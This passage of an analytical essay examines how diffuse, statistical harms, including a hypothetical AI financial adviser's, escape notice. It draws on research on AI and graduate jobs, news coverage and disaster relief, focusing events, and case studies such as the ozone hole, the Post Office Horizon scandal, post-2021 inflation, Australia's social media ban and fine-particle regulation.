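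Remote work and AI may also act together to reduce junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that firms that adopted remote work were more likely to adopt generative AI later. Suppose an employer stops hiring juniors only if its staff work remotely and it has AI tools to do the juniors' tasks. Removing either one would bring the jobs back, so the attributable fraction is 100% for each, and it makes no sense to divide the lost jobs between them.

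### No spike in graduate unemployment

If AI were keeping graduates out of work, we might expect unemployment among them to rise. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such a rise in the Current Population Survey, the source of the official American unemployment rate. They chose June to August 2026 because unemployment among recent graduates is especially high in summer and because 2026 may be the first year when enough workplaces used AI for an effect to show. They found no spike compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees.

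The unemployment rate can miss people who have given up, because it counts only those who are looking for work, as *AI and Young-adult Jobs*, from the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, notes. Fairlie and Wu added people who said they wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed. This wider rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it did not rise significantly in 2026 either. They also found some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations that allow remote work.

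These results conflict with the payroll findings less than they seem to. In the payroll data, the exposed occupations employed about 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, so an 11% fall in those occupations cut the group's total employment by about 6%. Growth in other occupations made up most of that loss, so the total fell by only 1.9%. A graduate who wanted to write software and now works in a shop counts as employed, so she does not raise the unemployment rate, although she may have lost the career she trained for.

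The finding is also consistent with a moderate effect on unemployment. According to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*, average summer unemployment among recent graduates has ranged from 6.3% to 7.8% since 2022. An effect of half a percentage point could easily go unnoticed within that range, just as the adviser's 10,000 cases could within a 2% swing. Comparing graduates with other groups removes some of this variation, but the survey covers few people of any given age and occupation. Fairlie and Wu say that larger effects could still come. But their evidence counts heavily against claims that AI has already caused mass unemployment among graduates.

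### What would settle it?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data would cover every job in the country, at frequent intervals, with each worker's age and occupation. Such records would show whether the 19% gap exists across the economy or mostly among ADP's clients. If they also tracked workers between employers, they would show where the missing young workers went.

They would not show why the gap opened, so researchers would also need to study jobs that are exposed to AI but hard to do remotely, and the reverse. Bank tellers and receptionists do work that AI could take over but cannot easily do it from home, while many therapists can work remotely and are less exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that among jobs that cannot be done remotely, young workers' employment still grew more slowly in the more exposed ones. This is some of the best evidence that remote work is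 not the whole explanation, but few of these jobs are among the most exposed to AI.

Exposure is also a poor substitute for knowing which employers use AI and when they started. ADP removes firms' names from its records, so the Stanford team cannot match them to information about AI use. Even if it could, comparing firms that use AI with those that don't could mislead, because firms that already planned to hire fewer people may be quicker to buy it. In *Graduating Into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) propose measuring exposure by college major, using the jobs that each major's graduates took before AI tools spread. This avoids counting later changes in the jobs graduates take as differences in exposure, but majors that lead to exposed jobs may also lead to remote ones.

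Asking employers gives limited evidence about whether AI is replacing junior workers. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms, who expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, especially at entry level. The survey also asked each manager to imagine needing extra capacity for entry-level work, randomly described as either routine or complex. Managers were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of a new employee when the work was complex. This makes it plausible that AI replaces juniors who do routine work, but the managers' actual hiring may differ from their answers.

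The most convincing evidence would come from a large company that gave AI tools to a randomly chosen half of its offices and compared how many juniors each half hired over the next few years. Neither interest rates nor the quality of graduates could then explain the difference. If the experiment included both remote and in-person offices, it would also show whether the effect of AI depended on remote work. Gaps as large as those in the payroll data would be much easier to detect this way than the adviser's effect. But the experiment would cover only one company, so it would miss any jobs that AI creates or destroys elsewhere.

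## How do news and politics choose which harms become events?

Even when researchers can measure a harm, most people will hear of it only if journalists report it. In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day, a month after the Columbine massacre, a 15-year-old shot and wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting at length and ignored the storm. About a year earlier, a storm of similar size killed 250 people in India when there was less competing news. The networks covered that storm, and within days the American ambassador declared it a disaster, which released American aid. He made no declaration for the 1999 storm, and its victims received nothing from the US government.

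*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) examines 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The evening news on the main American networks covered about 10% of them. The Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, usually the first American agency to respond, sent relief to 19%.

### Using the Olympics to isolate the effect of coverage

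Disasters that appeared on the news were 29 percentage points more likely to receive relief, but that does not show that coverage caused the relief. Worse disasters attract both reporters and aid, and officials who already plan to send aid may tip off reporters. Adjusting for the numbers of people killed and affected cut the gap to between 13 and 16 points, but the disasters may still have differed in other ways, such as how desperate the survivors were.

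The ideal test of whether news coverage affects disaster relief would choose at random which disasters to put on television. Eisensee and Strömberg used the Olympic Games as a close substitute. During the Games, the networks aired an average of 3.6 Olympic stories a day, which left less room for other news in a half-hour broadcast. The Games don't change how much damage a disaster does, so any drop in relief while they are on must come from something other than need.

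The researchers also measured how busy the news was each day by counting the minutes the networks gave to their top three segments. On 3 October 1995, when a jury acquitted the former football star O. J. Simpson of murder, those segments took up 16 and a half minutes, the most that year. For each disaster, they averaged this measure over the following 40 days.

| Competing news | Change in chance of coverage | Change in chance of relief |
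|---|---|---|
| Olympic Games | −5 points | −6 points |
| 2.4 more minutes a day on the top three segments | −4 points | −3 points |

If competing news affects relief only by pushing disasters off the air, the second row implies that about 75 of every 100 disasters that lost their coverage also lost their relief (3 / 4 = 0.75). Combining both kinds of competing news and adjusting for the numbers killed and affected, Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that coverage raised the chance of relief by 68 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from about 18 points to the maximum possible 100.

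It also applies only to marginal disasters, which the networks cover only on quiet news days. A catastrophe like the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami gets coverage and relief whatever else is in the news, and a small landslide usually gets neither. Across all disasters, coverage probably raises the chance of relief by no more than 16 percentage points on average.

The causal claim assumes that competing news is unrelated to how bad foreign disasters are, and that it reduces relief only by displacing coverage of them. Eisensee and Strömberg found no relation between competing news and the numbers killed or affected, which supports the first assumption. The second would fail if officials were too busy watching the Olympics, or dealing with whatever crisis fills the news, to think about a flood abroad. To test this, the researchers dropped the four summer Games that had caused political trouble, and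 the link between the Olympics and relief was just as strong. They also dropped the busiest third of each year's news, reasoning that a dull news day would not make an ambassador keener to declare a disaster. The estimate barely changed, although it became much less precise.

One reason for doubt is that the estimated effect of coverage on the probability of relief, using the Olympics alone, was about 110 percentage points, which is impossible. Chance could have inflated the estimate, but the Games may also reduce relief other than by displacing coverage. The estimate using competing news without the Olympics was 74 points, and a statistical test did not detect a conflict between the two, so I trust the direction of the effect much more than its size.

 

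To have the same chance of relief, a disaster at the busiest time for news had to kill about six times as many people as one at the quietest time, and a disaster during the Games had to kill about three times as many as one on an ordinary day.

Eisensee and Strömberg did not establish how coverage led to relief. Viewers may have lobbied their representatives, but ambassadors may also have wanted good publicity, or taken a broadcast as a sign that Americans cared. In the last two cases, coverage could have led to relief without public alarm.

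Coverage also affects private giving. Brown and Minty (2006), in *Media Coverage and Charitable Giving After the 2004 Tsunami*, followed online donations to eight American charities for 100 days. Each extra minute of tsunami coverage on the nightly news raised a typical charity's donations that day by 13.2% of its daily average. They got similar results using news of the Iraq war as the competing story, much as Eisensee and Strömberg used the Olympics. Only eight of about three dozen charities agreed to share their records, and for some of those, extra coverage made no difference or was associated with lower donations.

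### Volcanoes and food shortages

Coverage depended heavily on the type of disaster. The last column below shows how many people would have to die in each type of disaster, for every death in a volcanic eruption, for both to have the same chance of appearing on the news. The comparison is between disasters that are alike in other respects, such as the country and the number of people affected.

| Type of disaster | Number in the sample | Share on the evening news | Deaths needed per volcano death |
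|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 102 | 30% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 559 | 33% | 2 |
| Storm | 1,175 | 14% | 280 |
| Flood | 1,675 | 9% | 674 |
| Epidemic | 737 | 2% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 326 | 4% | 2,395 |
| Food shortage | 38 | 3% | 38,920 |

In their introduction, Eisensee and Strömberg round the largest figure to 40,000 and say it applies to droughts, but their table lists it under food shortages.

The estimate that a food shortage must kill 38,920 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of coverage comes from a fitted model, not from direct observation. In the model, a volcano is 64 percentage points more likely to be covered than a food shortage with the same death toll. The ratios imply that each tenfold rise in deaths adds about 14 points to the chance of coverage, so closing the gap takes about 4.6 tenfold rises, or roughly 39,000 times as many deaths.

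The average volcanic disaster in the data killed 853 people, and a food shortage would have to kill about 33 million to be as likely to make the news. The deadliest disaster of any kind in the data killed 1.3 million. The sample includes only 38 food shortages, of which about one made the news. Moving the estimate for food shortages by one standard error would change the ratio of deaths to about 7,500 or 200,000, depending on the direction. The ranking of sudden disasters above slow ones is much more reliable than the size of the ratio.

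Andrew Natsios, who later ran the US Agency for International Development, wrote that in slow disasters such as famines "there are fewer spectacular events to report on". Coverage also responded more to deaths than to other suffering. When the number of people killed rose tenfold, the chances of coverage and of relief each rose by about ten percentage points. When the number affected rose tenfold, the chance of relief rose by about the same amount, but the chance of coverage rose by only three points. This makes coverage less likely for a harm like the AI adviser's, which ruins people without killing them.

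Even the food shortages in this study were, in a sense, events. A disaster entered the database only if it killed at least ten people, affected at least 100, or led to a state of emergency or a call for international help. Chronic hunger that never led to an emergency is missing.

### Coverage compared with causes of death

News coverage of ordinary causes of death in rich countries shows the same pattern. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023 with their coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of those deaths and received 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism together received more than half the coverage, though homicide caused less than 1% of the deaths and terrorism killed 16 people. The three outlets' coverage differed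 little, despite their different politics.

In the *New York Times*, terrorism's share of coverage was more than 18,000 times its share of deaths. That ratio means less than it seems to, because with only 16 deaths, almost any coverage would make it enormous. Acisu (2025), who explains the method in a separate document, also notes that the count includes articles about terrorism in conflicts, but only deaths in the United States. The figures for heart disease and cancer do not have this problem. Acisu repeated the analysis with more than 200 American news sources and got similar results, though cancer received somewhat more coverage.

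Annenberg School for Communication's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death* describes a study by Calvin Isch of 823,406 articles published between 1999 and 2020. Isch found one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, and 36 articles for every death from terrorism. Articles about chronic diseases usually emphasised what individuals could do, while articles about sensational risks focused more on what governments could do. If reporters treated the adviser's harm like a chronic disease, readers might learn to budget more carefully, but few would think to write to a regulator.

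Slow causes of death sometimes get plenty of attention. Pilar, Eyler and colleagues (2020), in *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention*, found that poor diet received more media mentions than any other cause they studied, about 1.1 million a year, though people may like reading about food for reasons unrelated to dying. Tobacco received the fewest, about 169,000, although it caused nearly 16% of American deaths in 2017.

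It is less clear how much coverage shapes people's fears. Our World in Data cites a survey in which 33% of Americans who often followed local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their families, compared with 10% of those who rarely did. But worried people may also seek out crime news. Becker (2024), writing for the Technical University of Munich, describes a study there in which deaths among people's acquaintances influenced their perception of risk more than media coverage did. This would help people notice a diffuse harm only if they knew what had caused the deaths around them, or the debts in the adviser's case.

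### Is it a bias to report what is new?

Journalists can reply that news is not supposed to mirror mortality statistics. About 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so a headline based on the leading cause of death would be the same every morning. FlowingData's *Mortality in the news vs what we usually die from* (2025) makes this point about the Our World in Data comparison and adds that few people care to hear that death rates are the same as yesterday. Our World in Data largely agrees. It says that a newspaper that constantly covered heart disease and kidney failure would soon go out of business, and that Our World in Data's own articles do not match the scale of the world's problems either.

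This is a good defence of leaving out things that have not changed, but it does not explain why editors also leave out slow changes. Death rates from cancer and heart disease have fallen dramatically since the 1990s, which many people don't know. Yet Our World in Data, citing Isch, reports that real changes in death rates account for only a tiny fraction of changes in coverage. Homicides happen every day, but each one gives a reporter a victim, a place and perhaps a suspect. Editors seem to favour separate incidents, whether or not they tell readers anything new about the world.

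Whether to call this a bias depends on how people use the news. This way of choosing stories serves readers who want to know what happened yesterday, but it badly misleads anyone who treats the amount of coverage as a guide to which problems are largest. The disaster study suggests that American officials allocated relief partly according to coverage. The editors who led with the Atlanta shooting may have judged their audience correctly, but their choice didn't justify leaving storm victims in India without help.

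### Focusing events

Some incidents change what governments do as well as what people watch. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that a problem rarely gets official attention just because it is serious. It usually needs a push from something like a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's own experience. The push matters most when a workable policy already exists and politicians are willing to act on it.

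Thomas Birkland defined a potential focusing event precisely enough to test the idea. Such an event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and the harm falls mainly on one place or group. The public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time. The adviser's extra 10,000 cases a year are harmful but meet none of the other conditions.

The word "potential" matters because many such events change nothing. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he studied did change which issues dominated debate in their field. But a change in debate does not by itself change the law. Birkland and Schwaeble (2019), in *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, add that policymakers must also attend to the problem the event revealed and learn from it.

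Organised groups have a large influence on whether a disaster changes policy. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to explain why only some of them do. Birkland found that after an event, some groups try to widen the issue and others try to contain it. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 is a well-known case of a disaster changing policy. Congress had argued for years about who should pay for oil spills, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the year after the tanker ran aground in Alaska. Environmental groups were already organised, the pictures of the spill were dreadful, and much of the legislation had been through Congress before.

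Famous cases like this make focusing events look more powerful than they are, because people remember the disasters that led to laws. The disaster study also includes the forgotten ones. About 90% of the disasters in its sample never appeared on the American evening news, and 85% of those that did appeared on only one day. These were foreign disasters, and Americans would pay more attention to disasters at home, but suddenness and death were not enough to guarantee coverage.

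### Hazards that institutions play down

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), by Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Paul Slovic and colleagues, describes how the people who pass on information about a hazard can make it seem larger or smaller. Scientists, officials, reporters, campaigners and neighbours select, simplify and repeat what they hear, which can strengthen or weaken the message. The reaction can then spread far beyond the people originally at risk, through lost sales, lawsuits and new regulations.

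The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is a standard example of amplification. It killed nobody at the time, but by Eisensee and Strömberg's measure it produced the busiest day for news in 1979. Radon in basements is an example of the reverse, which the theory calls attenuation. Because nobody is to blame for the gas, few people who could pass on the warning have a reason to do so forcefully.

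Attenuation can happen without a cover-up. Suppose 500 of the adviser's 10,000 extra victims suspect it and complain to the company. Support staff pass one complaint in ten to the safety team, which passes one in ten of those to a regulator. The regulator receives five complaints a year, sees no pattern and has nothing to tell reporters. The staff would be right to doubt most of the complaints they read, because many people whose debts had nothing to do with the adviser would blame it too.

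The company also has self-interested reasons to keep the number small, including lawsuits and lost customers. The theory describes both kinds of attenuation well, but it is poor at predicting which hazards will be attenuated. Almost any public reaction fits the theory, since a strong one counts as amplification and a weak one as attenuation. Calling a reaction too weak also requires an independent estimate of the harm, and there is none in the adviser's case.

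### Creeping crises

A threat can also develop in full view while the authorities deal with only parts of it. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, call this a creeping crisis. By their definition, it threatens widely shared values or the systems people need to live, and it develops over time and in different places, with smaller incidents as early warnings. Attention to it rises and falls, and the authorities never address it fully. Their examples include climate change, antibiotic resistance and the build-up of personal data held by companies and governments.

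They distinguish creeping crises from chronic problems such as poverty and congested roads, which are familiar and expected to continue by most people. A creeping crisis is new and uncertain, and could still mobilise a whole society. A steady 10,000 extra bankruptcies a year would probably count as a chronic problem, if anyone noticed them. If the adviser's harm kept growing until it threatened banks or public services, it would be closer to a creeping crisis.

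Boin and colleagues point out that treating a symptom can make the underlying threat harder to deal with, because attention then moves elsewhere. For example, the national debt fund imagined earlier runs out of money in its sixth year, and the families it turns away make the news. The government could end both the queues and the coverage by giving the fund more money, but the adviser would go on adding a thousand cases a year.

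Politicians have reasons to stop there. An official who declares a crisis becomes responsible for it and may have to explain why nobody acted sooner. The threat may not fully develop until after the official has left office. There may be no known solution, and voters may value whatever is causing the harm, as the adviser's 100 million users presumably do. Sometimes an incident forces politicians to act, as when the murder of a lawyer in Amsterdam in 2019 made organised crime a political priority after years of expert warnings.

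Boin and colleagues offer a definition and a list of questions, but they have not tested the idea on data. They acknowledge that the idea is much easier to apply in hindsight, when it is clear which early warnings came to nothing, and that a government can lose the public's trust by acting too early. Their remark that a problem's characteristics "do not seem to matter much" to the attention it gets may hold for the size of a harm, but the disaster study suggests that its form matters a great deal.

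### A harm that is never new

The adviser does the same harm every day, and nobody could report any one household's ruin as an incident the adviser caused. Rules that require companies to report AI incidents can miss this kind of harm too, because someone must first recognise that an incident has occurred.

Journalists can find fresh events in an old story. Brown and Minty recorded coverage of the tsunami rising again when two former presidents toured the region, when a custody battle began over an infant survivor known as Baby 81, and when the disaster was three months old. A lawsuit, a leaked memo, a hearing or a statistician's report could likewise renew coverage of the adviser. All of these depend on somebody having already found the harm, or at least having strong grounds to suspect it.

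A report on extra bankruptcies is also likely to be a marginal story, which editors run on a quiet day and drop on a busy one. Unlike a storm, it comes out on a date someone can choose. A campaigner can avoid publishing during the Olympics, and a company that has to disclose the figures can release them on election night.

Campaigners can keep bringing a continuing harm to the news, whereas a storm loses its chance of coverage within weeks. If campaigners against the adviser tried every month, and each attempt independently had a 10% chance of reaching the evening news, they would have a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in a year. The real figure would probably be lower, because editors who had turned the story down in March would find it even less new in April. One evening's coverage might also persuade an official to open an inquiry without alarming many viewers, just as a broadcast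 seems to have persuaded ambassadors to declare disasters.

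## When have diffuse harms caused alarm, or been curbed without it?

The AI adviser is an invented example, but real harms have been just as thinly spread, or as slow to come to light. In four well-known cases since the 1980s, the public eventually became alarmed. In a fifth, American regulators have been reducing the harm for almost thirty years while most people have given it little thought.

### The ozone hole

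In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. More ultraviolet light causes more skin cancer, so the predicted harm was statistical as well as diffuse. South Atlantic News' *The hole in the ozone layer* cites a United Nations estimate that, without the treaty that later restricted these gases, the world could have had 14% more cases of skin cancer by 2030. By that estimate, CFCs would have caused about one case in eight (0.14 ÷ 1.14), though doctors could not have identified which cases those were.

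The warning worried many Americans, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most aerosol products. Public interest then declined, according to EBSCO's *Researchers Discover a Hole in the Ozone Layer*, although manufacturers kept using CFCs in refrigerators and foam. Also in 1978, NASA launched a satellite with an instrument for measuring ozone, but its designers had not built it to track changes as small as scientists were predicting.

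On 16 May 1985, three British scientists, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported in *Nature* that ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen steeply in recent springs. Nobody had predicted so large a loss. The scientists showed the loss in a simple graph, and the press paid little attention at first.

NASA's scientists then turned their satellite's 140,000 daily readings into maps of the southern hemisphere that used a few strong colours to show ranges of ozone. In November *The New York Times* printed one of these maps and described a hole. The word was misleading, since some ozone remains even at the centre. But the few colours gave it a clear edge, much as the record of frozen winters turned a gradual change in temperature into a yes or a no. The hole also came back every spring, which gave television producers something new to show each year, and so it came about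 as close to being a focusing event as a slow harm can.

On 16 September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to phase the gases out completely.

Much of the groundwork for the Montreal Protocol came before the world saw a picture of the ozone hole, so alarm at the picture can't fully explain the treaty. Twenty countries had signed a convention to protect the ozone layer by March 1985, two months before the paper in *Nature* that reported the hole. American companies had already found substitutes for CFCs in spray cans. The negotiators agreed to leave the hole out of their discussions because no theory yet explained it, and scientists announced some of the most important findings about its cause two weeks after the signing. Even in the United States, ozone received less attention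 in those years than the *Challenger* explosion or the Chernobyl disaster.

The maps probably still mattered. Robert Watson, the NASA scientist who chaired the international scientific assessment, showed delegates pictures of the hole early in the talks. One delegate later compared this to evidence that a judge strikes from the record after the jury has heard it. *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, published by UKRI, Britain's national research funding agency, cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that the treaty would have come five to ten years later without the discovery. The estimate is rough because it depends on guessing what diplomats would have done. But the evidence from the talks suggests that alarm among a few scientists and officials may have mattered more than public alarm.

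### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999 Britain's state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed sub-postmasters run most branches, and their contracts made them liable for missing money. Horizon sometimes reported shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office demanded the money and prosecuted many of the people who could not explain the shortfalls.

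The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 sub-postmasters between 1999 and 2015. Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry’s Report*, a law firm's summary, refers to over 700. The larger figure probably includes cases that other prosecutors brought using Horizon data.

Each of these people was severely and obviously harmed, but the harm as a whole was hard to see. A thousand convictions over 16 years is about 60 a year, in a network of more than 11,000 branches. Courts dealt with the cases one at a time, and each looked to neighbours like ordinary theft by a shopkeeper. Only the Post Office could easily see all the cases together, and it had every reason to believe its own software. A public inquiry later concluded that its senior staff should have known the system was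 faulty, but they kept insisting it was accurate.

The convictions were also only the most visible part of the harm. Many sub-postmasters paid the supposed shortfalls out of their own pockets, and their cases never reached court. Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly* lists more than £1.2 billion paid in redress to 9,100 people, around nine times the number convicted.

In May 2009 the trade magazine *Computer Weekly* named seven sub-postmasters and told their stories, but the articles caused little public stir. Later that year Alan Bates, one of the seven, helped found an alliance of victims. In 2019, 555 sub-postmasters won in the High Court, where the judge found that Horizon had contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls. The government set up the inquiry in 2020, and in 2021 the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions. Newspapers covered each step, but most people still paid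 little attention.

That changed in the first week of January 2024, when the broadcaster ITV showed a four-part drama, *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*. More than a million people signed a petition to strip the Post Office's former chief executive of an honour, and on 9 January she said she would return it. The next day the prime minister promised a law to clear the victims as a group, and Parliament passed it in May.

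Bates and the others had been named in print for almost 15 years, so naming them cannot explain the change. This fits the laboratory evidence, which only weakly supports the idea that identifying victims matters. The drama reached millions of people on the same few evenings, and its four episodes gave them time to get to know the victims and dislike those who had pursued them. It also came out in a holiday week, when there is usually little competing news, and in a year when the government had to call an election.

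The drama would probably have had much less effect in 2009. By 2024 a judge had already ruled on the software, so ministers did not have to decide whether the sub-postmasters were telling the truth, and the victims had an organisation that could tell reporters what it wanted. Alarm did not settle everything quickly. Five of the six volumes of the inquiry's report are still some months from publication, according to its chair (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). The police are waiting for the whole report before recommending charges, according to *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, a post on the Post Office Scandal website.

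### Prices after 2021

Inflation alarmed people without a campaign or a television drama. Annual inflation in the United States rose from 1.4% in January 2021 to 9.1% in June 2022. The harm was diffuse, adding a little to every bill, but people could see it without statistics.

Stantcheva (2024), in *Why Do We Dislike Inflation?*, reports two surveys of Americans from December 2023 and January 2024. One asked 1,500 people detailed questions, and the other let 504 people answer in their own words. Respondents' main complaint was that prices rise faster than pay, so they can buy less. Many said they had cut back or put off purchases, and people on low incomes said they had postponed buying essentials. Respondents also reported stress and anger, and many ranked inflation above other economic and social problems.

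They also had someone to blame. Republicans more often blamed the government or President Joe Biden, and Democrats more often blamed businesses. Inflation has many causes, including the pandemic's disruption of supply and the war in Ukraine, but people did not need to sort these out before becoming angry. Inflation shows that a harm can cause alarm even when people disagree about its cause, as long as they are sure it is happening.

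By the time of the surveys, inflation had fallen to about 3%, but according to Axios' *Getting over high inflation is going to take some time* (2024), the median respondent thought it was 5%. 80% said that prices systematically rise faster than wages, although average hourly pay in the United States had risen faster than prices during 2023. Stantcheva found that people tend to credit a pay rise to their own performance, even when part of it makes up for inflation. A worker who gets a 5% raise while prices rise 4% may therefore feel that she earned the raise and that inflation took most of it away.

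Shopping gives people regular evidence about prices, though it is biased towards what they buy often. In *Exposure to Grocery Prices and Inflation Expectations*, D'Acunto, Malmendier and colleagues (2021) matched American households' scanned purchases with their members' expectations about prices. They found that people gave more weight to goods they bought frequently than to goods that took up more of their budget, and more weight to price rises than to price cuts.

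Suppose a family buys milk 50 times a year at $4 and large packs of meat 10 times a year at $60. The price of milk rises by 20% and the price of meat stays the same. Milk accounts for $200 of the $800 the family spends, so its total spending rises by 5%. But milk accounts for 50 of the family's 60 purchases, so if the family judged by frequency alone, it would think prices had risen by about 17%.

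D'Acunto and colleagues surveyed people in 2015 and 2016, when inflation was about 1%. On average, people expected 4.67% over the next year, yet there was no public alarm about prices. Overestimating inflation therefore isn't enough to cause alarm. The sudden rise in inflation after 2021 probably mattered more. Few people protest inflation of 2% a year, the rate that many central banks aim for, though it doubles prices in about 35 years.

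The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, had a legal duty to keep prices stable and a new inflation figure every month. It raised interest rates from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5% by the middle of 2023. It might well have done so without public anger, since its job is to respond to inflation. The anger also lasted longer than the high inflation, because lower inflation does not bring prices back down. After a year of 9% inflation and a year of 3%, something that used to cost $100 costs about $112. Governing parties lost support in many elections in 2024, and commentators often blamed prices, though voters had other grievances too.

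### Teenagers and social media

In 2024 Australia's parliament voted to stop children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms, while researchers were still arguing about how much harm the platforms did. In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski had estimated that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the differences in well-being between adolescents. Others, including Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt, replied that such averages hide greater harm to girls who use social media heavily. A US Surgeon General's advisory, cited by CBS News' *60 Minutes*, reported that more than three hours of social media a day can double the risk of problems such as depression and anxiety. But unhappy teenagers may also spend more time online, so this link does not show how much of their unhappiness social media causes.

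A small average effect could still be a serious statistical harm. Suppose 10% of teenagers would be in severe distress without social media, and that it lowers everyone's well-being by a tenth of a standard deviation. If well-being follows a bell curve, the share in severe distress rises to about 11.9%. That is about 19,000 more in a population of a million teenagers, yet the change would barely show in a survey of average well-being. Parents could not see this increase either, but they could see that their child was always looking at a phone.

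Australia's ban on social media for under-16s began with what parents saw in their own children. Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, announced a plan for his state in 2024 after his wife, Annabel West, urged him to act. Other parents had been telling her they felt unable to control their children's phone use. CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges* reports that the national government followed quickly, with the support of both main parties, and that polls show most Australians in favour.

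The campaign also had identified victims. In 2022 a criminal in his 40s posed as a teenager online and persuaded a boy called Mac Holdsworth to share an intimate photo, then demanded money and sent the photo to Mac's friends and family. Mac took his own life the next year. His father, Wayne, has since spoken about the dangers of social media at more than 100 schools. But a stranger blackmailed Mac, and researchers were disputing whether ordinary social media use makes teenagers unhappy. A story about one harm can build support for a law against another, and people may not notice the difference.

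The law took effect on 10 December 2025. It requires platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Within days, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to *Ten Months Logged Out?*, an article in the Australian church magazine Insights. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, is following more than 4,000 families to find out what changed. These early results come from Insights and Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia's Social Media Ban*.

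| | Before the ban | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children using social media at all | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children using messaging apps every day | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media in the past four weeks | 23.3% | 33.3% |

The share of children with accounts fell by a fifth, but the share using social media fell by only a twentieth. Among children who still had an account, roughly one in two reported never having faced an age check. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports a separate study of 408 adolescents by the University of Newcastle in Australia. The study found that more than 85% of under-16s still used the restricted platforms, some through fake or borrowed accounts.

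The Newcastle researchers found insufficient evidence of any substantial early effect, which is consistent with the regulator's figures. Reliably detecting a fall from 85.9% to 81.5% between two separate groups would require about 1,100 children in each. The Newcastle team needed fewer because it followed the same adolescents over time, but only some of its 408 participants were under 16. Neither study yet shows whether teenagers are happier, and the researchers say the law's full effects may take years to appear.

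Alarm quickly produced a law, but the law dealt with the most visible part of the problem, children having accounts. Three researchers cited by Khaama Press argue that governments should instead tackle addictive design and data collection. Australia's parliament responded to the early results in September 2026 with tougher enforcement measures. Other countries, including Britain, Spain and Norway, have moved towards similar laws, though France's top court blocked a ban for under-15s.

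### Fine particles

Fine particles are specks of pollution less than 2.5 micrometres across, from sources such as power plants, vehicles and wildfires. They are too small to see individually, and the deaths they cause look like ordinary deaths from heart and lung disease. Scientists measured the danger with cohort studies, which follow large groups of people for years. In 1993 a Harvard team reported on 8,111 adults it had followed in six American cities for at least 14 years. After adjusting for smoking and other risks, the team found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city, Steubenville, Ohio, than in the least polluted, Portage, Wisconsin. A much larger study in 1995 also found higher death rates in more polluted cities.

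In 1997 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set the first American limits on fine particles, including an annual average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air. It lowered the annual limit to 12 in 2012 and to 9 in 2024. The agency estimated that the 2024 cut would prevent 4,500 premature deaths, 2,000 hospital visits and more than 800,000 cases of asthma symptoms (AP, 2026).

About three million Americans die each year, so 4,500 is roughly 0.15% of all deaths, a much smaller proportional change than the AI adviser's 1%. If everyone benefited equally, each person's yearly risk of dying would fall by about one in 75,000, and a trial would need about 800 million people in each group to detect this reliably.

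The EPA could regulate a harm this small because it estimated the 4,500 deaths instead of trying to detect them directly. Researchers measure the effect where differences in exposure are large, then apply the result to smaller differences. Steubenville's air, for example, had about 19 micrograms more fine particles per cubic metre than Portage's. If risk rises in a straight line with pollution, the gap in death rates between the two cities implies that a difference of 3 micrograms changes the death rate by about 4%. The EPA used the same method with later and larger studies.

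The same approach might reveal the adviser's harm, because some people would use the adviser far more than others. The comparison would be less reliable, though, because people choose how often to ask for financial advice, while they rarely choose a city based on its fine-particle pollution.

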